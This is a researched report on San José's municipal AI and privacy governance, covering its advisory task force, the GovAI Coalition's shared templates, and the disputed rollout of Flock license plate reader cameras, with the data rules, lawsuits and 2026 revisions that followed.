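The most important meeting for AI was on October 25, 2023. According to the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting* (2023), members were to discuss drafts of the citywide AI policy and of an AI agreement for vendors. This was eight months before the policy took effect, early enough for their comments to matter. But the city's list of meetings has no minutes for that day, so it is hard to tell whether the comments changed anything. The task force did not meet again until April 11, 2024, after the handbook had come out. In July 2024, twelve days after the policy took effect,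 the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting* (2024) again listed updates on AI governance.

By then the task force was less independent than its name suggests. The 2023 and 2024 agendas list three city officials as members, including Tawfik, who belonged to the group advising on the AI policy and then signed the policy. The seven outside members in October 2023 came from the ACLU, Cisco, San José State University, the University of California, Berkeley, the company Privatus, and the governments of Washington State and Los Angeles County. The ACLU was the only civil-rights or civil-liberties group among them.

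The task force has met roughly quarterly, the schedule set in its original charter. The City of San José requires two meetings a year and lists 13 from January 2023 through April 8, 2026: four in 2023, three in 2024, four in 2025 and two in 2026.

### The GovAI Coalition and the program in 2026

San José's documents have spread through the GovAI Coalition, a network the city founded to share AI rules among governments. About 50 agencies joined its first video call in November 2023. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. San José Spotlight reported that the coalition offers model documents that other governments can copy.

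The copying is visible in the documents' wording. The City of San José's *AI Policy Manual* closely follows the wording of the handbook, with "[Agency]" in place of the city's name. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* still includes a question about whether "the City of San José" can review a vendor's studies. Its sample answers for a fictitious audio product mention the product's "impact on transit performance", a phrase from LYT's answers about buses. The City of Sacramento's AI policy has the same heading as San José's, "Guiding Principles for Responsible AI Systems", which suggests a common source. Coalition membership figures are weaker evidence of influence, because an agency can join without adopting any of the templates.

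On April 7, 2026, the Council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with no board seat reserved for San José. The GovAI Coalition has since become a project of the Hopewell Fund, its fiscal sponsor, according to the coalition's job advertisement *Executive Director*.

StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit* reports that officials also approved an updated framework for AI and data that same week. The article describes the framework's aim as formalizing how the city evaluates and deploys AI but does not list new requirements. The handbook's March 2024 edition may therefore be out of date. Meanwhile, the city's largest public-sector union was asking for a ban on using AI to replace workers, which the 2024 policy does not address. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the register as active, but it last updated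 that listing in January 2025, so the listing is weak evidence that the register is active in 2026.

San José still handles AI and privacy together. The city's *About the Information Technology Department* lists "AI and Privacy" as one of the department's seven core service areas. In January 2026, the city's *AI and Privacy Senior Analyst* (2026) advertised a full-time post paying about $118,000 to $144,000 a year. The city's *AI and Privacy Analyst I/II* describes another post as temporary, with funding expected through June 30, 2026, and a possible extension. The city hired its first privacy analyst on similar terms.

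## The license plate reader dispute

License plate readers have tested San José's privacy policy more publicly than any other technology. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the time and place, so police can later look up where a car has been. Between 2021 and 2025, the city expanded from a four-camera trial to a network of nearly 500. During that time, two task force members resigned and civil-liberties groups sued.

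### Approval before advice

In September 2021 the Council approved a trial of four license plate cameras from the Atlanta company Flock Safety at Monterey Road and Curtner Avenue, an intersection with a record of fatal accidents. Police had used plate readers on patrol cars for years, but these cameras would stay in one place and photograph traffic all day. The four cost just under $10,000, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *Flock Catchers*. In November the Council voted unanimously to spend $250,000 in federal COVID relief money on more readers and told staff to return in early 2022 with a review of the rules for the data.

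The privacy review lagged behind these votes. The Digital Privacy Office opened only in October, after the Council had approved the trial, and Vice dates the published privacy impact assessment to November. The trial was also late. The following March, city staff still described the four cameras as a future purchase, so the Council seems to have funded the expansion before the trial could produce any results.

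The city consulted the task force last. Albert Gehami, who had become the Digital Privacy Officer in October, sent members an agenda on December 9 that mentioned the trial and draft rules for plate readers. The meeting took place on March 3, 2022, and lasted an hour. Metro Silicon Valley reported that members were first told there about a contract with a plate reader company. They asked to see the contract but could not read it until the newspaper published it.

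### What the members said on March 3

Four outside members attended, along with two police officials. The City of San José's final minutes give an objection from each member:

- Victor Sin of the ACLU said that the organization broadly opposes the use of license plate readers.
- Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University said that the city should not deploy them until it had clarified and changed parts of the draft rules, including the authorized uses, sharing with other agencies, and who could request an audit.
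- Roxana Marachi of the NAACP wanted to avoid mistakes that had "terrorized innocent citizens" in other cities, and asked whether anyone could audit the system.
- Harvey Jang of Cisco warned that once the city held this much personal data, court orders or public-records requests could force it to disclose some.

Only Sin objected to the technology itself. Better rules could in principle have met the other objections. Members and police did agree that the city should be as open as possible about how, where and when it uses the readers. Members also wanted a record of who searched the system, when, and for what. They asked the city to collect enough data to judge whether the readers work, such as the number of investigations they help resolve.

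The first draft of the minutes left much of this out. Emails the city later released show that Gehami sent the draft to members about an hour and a half after the meeting. Members objected that it omitted their input. Gehami apologized the same day for "the misrepresentation in the minutes", explaining that taking notes while running the meeting had been hard, so they mostly covered final thoughts and next steps. The corrected minutes went online the next day, with the objections and links to articles members had recommended.

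This looks like haste rather than concealment. One member assured the others by email that the meeting had not been contentious. But if nobody had complained, the public record would have shown mostly the points of agreement. The minutes from 2018 to 2020 are also brief and may have similar gaps.

### "Supported" by the task force

On March 17, thirteen days after the minutes were corrected, Gehami told the Council's public safety committee that various stakeholders had supported the license plate reader effort, "especially from the Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce".

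Marachi disputed this at the same meeting, telling the committee that members had asked "very serious questions that were not covered in this report". The ACLU had already sent the committee a letter opposing the license plate readers. Gehami may have meant that members supported the work on transparency and audits, which would be true. But a council member would probably have understood him to mean that the city's outside experts endorsed the readers, and the minutes don't show any outside member doing so.

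The city also overstated public support. Its privacy assessment originally described the public reaction as "overwhelmingly positive", with 80 percent of respondents "very comfortable" with the trial. After Marachi asked how many people had responded, the city revised the document to disclose eleven respondents, of whom eight were very comfortable and one was uncomfortable. Eight of eleven is 73 percent, so the original figure was either wrong or based on a slightly different count. Eleven volunteers are far too few to represent a city of about a million people.

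Two members resigned that spring. The first, whose name the city redacted from the released emails, left in late March. This member wrote that the city should ask for advice "ahead of the decision on whether or not to implement a technology" and that three or four meetings a year were too few. The member also wrote that officials described merely asking the task force questions as "support". Marachi resigned on May 12, writing that city leaders cared more about corporate partnerships and surveillance technology than about residents' privacy. In an interview with Metro Silicon Valley, Marachi wondered whether the city had invited critics in order to keep their criticism out of public view.

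The complaint about timing is well supported, since both Council votes came before the briefing. The evidence about motives is much weaker. An official who wanted to hide the criticism would have had little reason to publish it in the minutes a day after the meeting.

### The city's reply

A city spokesperson told Vice that the task force "is not an approval body". That is correct under its charter, but it doesn't address the complaint, because the critics were not asking for a veto and an advisory body can still give its advice before the decision.

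The city had a better case on outreach and on the rules themselves. Officials said they had notified more than 100 community organizations about the trial through the Mayor's Gang Prevention Task Force, and promised a stronger outreach plan. Gehami had told members in March that the city would consider all their recommendations but would not adopt every one, and that a point about the limited evidence that the readers worked was already going into the draft.

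The task force then met twice in June 2022. The City of San José's agenda for June 8 covers the draft rules, the outreach plan and possible new members. On June 30 members returned to the rules, and the city asked for feedback on its coming presentation to the Council. That agenda includes an "Input-Action Matrix", presumably a table of members' suggestions and the city's responses. The city therefore consulted the task force before the Council voted on the rules, but not before the Council voted to buy the cameras.

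### The rules of September 2022

The Council approved the Data Usage Protocol for license plate readers on September 20, 2022. By then city staff had taken the proposal to about 100 community organizations, five neighborhoods where cameras might go, and over 200 families. The City of San José describes the response as "generally positive" but doesn't report how many people were for or against the proposal.

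The main rules appear in the August 22 version, the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocol (DUP) for Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Technology* (2022):

- Police may use the data to investigate any felony or misdemeanor and to find missing people who are at risk. They may also use readers to detect traffic violations such as running a red light, but staff must review each case before issuing a ticket.
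- They may not use it to investigate anyone's immigration status or to monitor lawful activities, such as protests. The city may not sell it.
- The department keeps the data for one year, or longer if it is evidence in a criminal case.
- Other law enforcement agencies in California may get access, but each needs its own agreement with San José and may not pass the data on.
- Signs must stand at major entrances to the city and near the cameras, even though the privacy policy exempts police from giving notice.
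- The department must report every year on the number of plates read, the number that matched a list of wanted vehicles, the records that officers accessed, and the system's accuracy.

Several of these rules address the concerns that members raised in March.

| Concern | What the protocol provides |
|---|---|
| Broad authorized uses (Raicu) | A fixed list of uses, though it includes investigating any misdemeanor |
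| Sharing with other agencies (Raicu) | A separate agreement with each agency, and a log of its searches |
| Who can request audits (Raicu) | A deputy police chief directs random audits; the Council or the Digital Privacy Officer can order more |
| Stops based on mistaken alerts (Marachi) | Officers must try to verify an alert before they restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of it |
| Whether anyone can audit searches (Marachi) | A log of each user, time, search and purpose, which the department keeps for at least two years |
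| Forced disclosure (Jang) | None where a law or court order requires disclosure |
| Any use of the readers (Sin) | None |

This match is closer than that between the members' early requests and the 2019 Privacy Principles, but not all of it is due to the task force. The Council's original motion had already banned sharing with immigration authorities, and Gehami's emails show that the draft limited sharing before the March meeting led to new advice.

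The protocol also has important gaps. Members had asked for data on effectiveness, but the annual report only has to include "detail on value to the department", which need not mean a count of solved cases. The protocol sets no penalty for an officer who misuses the data. And it lets police search a year of records without a warrant, which later became the central issue in court.

### The refusal to pool data

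The privacy review's clearest effect was on data sharing. A vendor proposed putting San José's pictures and plate data in a cloud database open to every law enforcement agency that used the vendor's system. The privacy officer rejected the proposal. According to the City of San José, other agencies could have searched the data without the city's approval, including for purposes the city prohibits, such as immigration enforcement.

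In an email on the day of the March meeting, Gehami discussed a new report in which the ACLU warned that connecting a camera to Flock's system could mean joining a nationwide surveillance network. San José kept the cameras but stayed out of the shared database.

The contract still left some questions open. It gave Flock a license to use the city's data in "aggregated" form. City officials told Metro Silicon Valley that this covered statistics such as the total number of pictures, and that Flock had no access to the pictures themselves. The contract also included a product called Wing, which can bring in footage from a city's other cameras. Officials said they were not using it during the trial.

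The software also has to enforce a refusal like this. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, a group critical of the readers, alleged that Flock had let agencies outside California reach Californian data, either by changing settings without permission or by making technical mistakes. Hofer was speaking about the state in general, so the allegation does not establish that anyone reached San José's data this way. But if it is true, a city can't rely on its written rules alone and would have to check the access logs.

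### From four cameras to 474

By the 2026 debate, the city had 474 Flock cameras. News reports usually round this to "nearly 500", and one count of all devices exceeds 500. The cameras scan hundreds of millions of plates a year, according to KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José’s Flock Cameras Don’t Invade Privacy*. Four cameras at one intersection can show that a driver passed through it, but with 474, police can reconstruct much of a driver's routine. The 2022 protocol covered any number of cameras, so the expansion did not by itself require new rules.

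On November 18, 2025, the ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the city, its police chief and its mayor on behalf of two nonprofits, the Services, Immigrant Rights and Education Network (SIREN) and the California chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR-CA). According to EFF's *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025), the nonprofits argue that searching the database without a warrant violates the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and its guarantee of privacy. They want a court to end the practice. The protocol permits these searches, so their case doesn't depend on police breaking it.

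The ACLU had held a seat on the task force since 2018. Its objection did not change the city's decision in 2022, and the task force had no way to pursue the objection further.

### The 2026 revisions

On March 10, 2026, after about 100 people spoke, the Council voted unanimously to keep the cameras under tighter rules. The biggest change cut data retention from one year to 30 days, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). The Council also banned cameras near places of worship, consulates, abortion clinics and facilities offering gender-affirming care. CAIR reported that agencies requesting data now face stricter documentation and authentication requirements. Particle.news' *San José Tightens License Plate Reader Rules* adds that the Council prohibited combining the readers with facial recognition and asked the city manager to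 look into other vendors.

Government Technology reported that police had separately turned off a federal sharing setting to block requests from agencies identified as federal. Andrew Crocker, who directs EFF's surveillance litigation, called the police department's revisions "extremely limited reforms".

The shorter retention period is still a major change, since searches now cover only the past month. It also casts doubt on what city officials told Metro Silicon Valley in 2022, that California law required them to keep the data for a year. The newspaper pointed out that a 2015 state law lets agencies set their own period. The police department had paid Flock an extra $300 per camera for the longer storage, according to Reason's *San Jose's Creepy and Deeply Intrusive ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026).

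The one-year retention period stayed in place through the privacy review, the June 2022 consultations and the Council's vote on the protocol. The city shortened it less than four months after the lawsuit, while Mountain View and other nearby cities were dropping Flock. This timing suggests that outside pressure did more to shorten retention than the city's own procedure, though Police Chief Paul Joseph proposed the change and may have had other reasons.

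There is no clear evidence that the city consulted the task force about the revisions. The task force has two listed meetings in 2026, and at most one took place before the vote. The other, which the City of San José dates to April 8, took place four weeks after it. If members first discussed the new rules at the April meeting, the city repeated the mistake that had led to the resignations.

### The court cases

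On October 2, 2026, Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj of the Santa Clara County Superior Court dismissed the SIREN and CAIR-CA lawsuit. The judge followed a 2024 state appeals court ruling that a set of street cameras in San Diego did not invade privacy. Menconi (2026) reported in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* that, under that reasoning, drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets.

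The two sides disagree about whether combining many observations made in public can reveal something private. The city argued that its network works like ordinary surveillance cameras, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*. Anyone on the sidewalk can see a passing car, and a camera records the same thing. The plaintiffs respond that nobody on the sidewalk can look up where the car was on each previous day. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, argue that the judge ignored US Supreme Court decisions on this kind of accumulated data, including one from earlier in 2026.

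City Attorney Susana Alcala Wood told KQED that the decision validated the city's "deployment and oversight" of the readers, which overstates what it decided about oversight. The judge ruled on a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not show a violation of the law. Such a ruling is made without a trial on whether police followed the protocol or whether anyone checked that they did.

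*Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (Cedar News, November 25, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are appealing. The city also faces a federal class action, *Tan v. City of San Jose*, which three residents filed on April 15, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry of the same name. The residents want police to delete the data or block access to it after 24 hours unless police have a warrant or a recognized exception applies. Their case relies on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the October dismissal did not end it.

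### How typical the case is

The dispute is a poor guide to how the privacy policy usually works. It is well documented because members resigned, journalists obtained emails and advocates went to court, none of which happens when a review goes smoothly. The Council also approved the trial before the city had a privacy office, so some of the early failures may reflect a slow start.

But the policy matters most for technologies like plate readers. They record people who haven't agreed to it, the police wanted them, and the Council had already set aside money for them. The review produced detailed rules and kept the city's data out of a shared database. There is no sign that it ever put the purchase in doubt.
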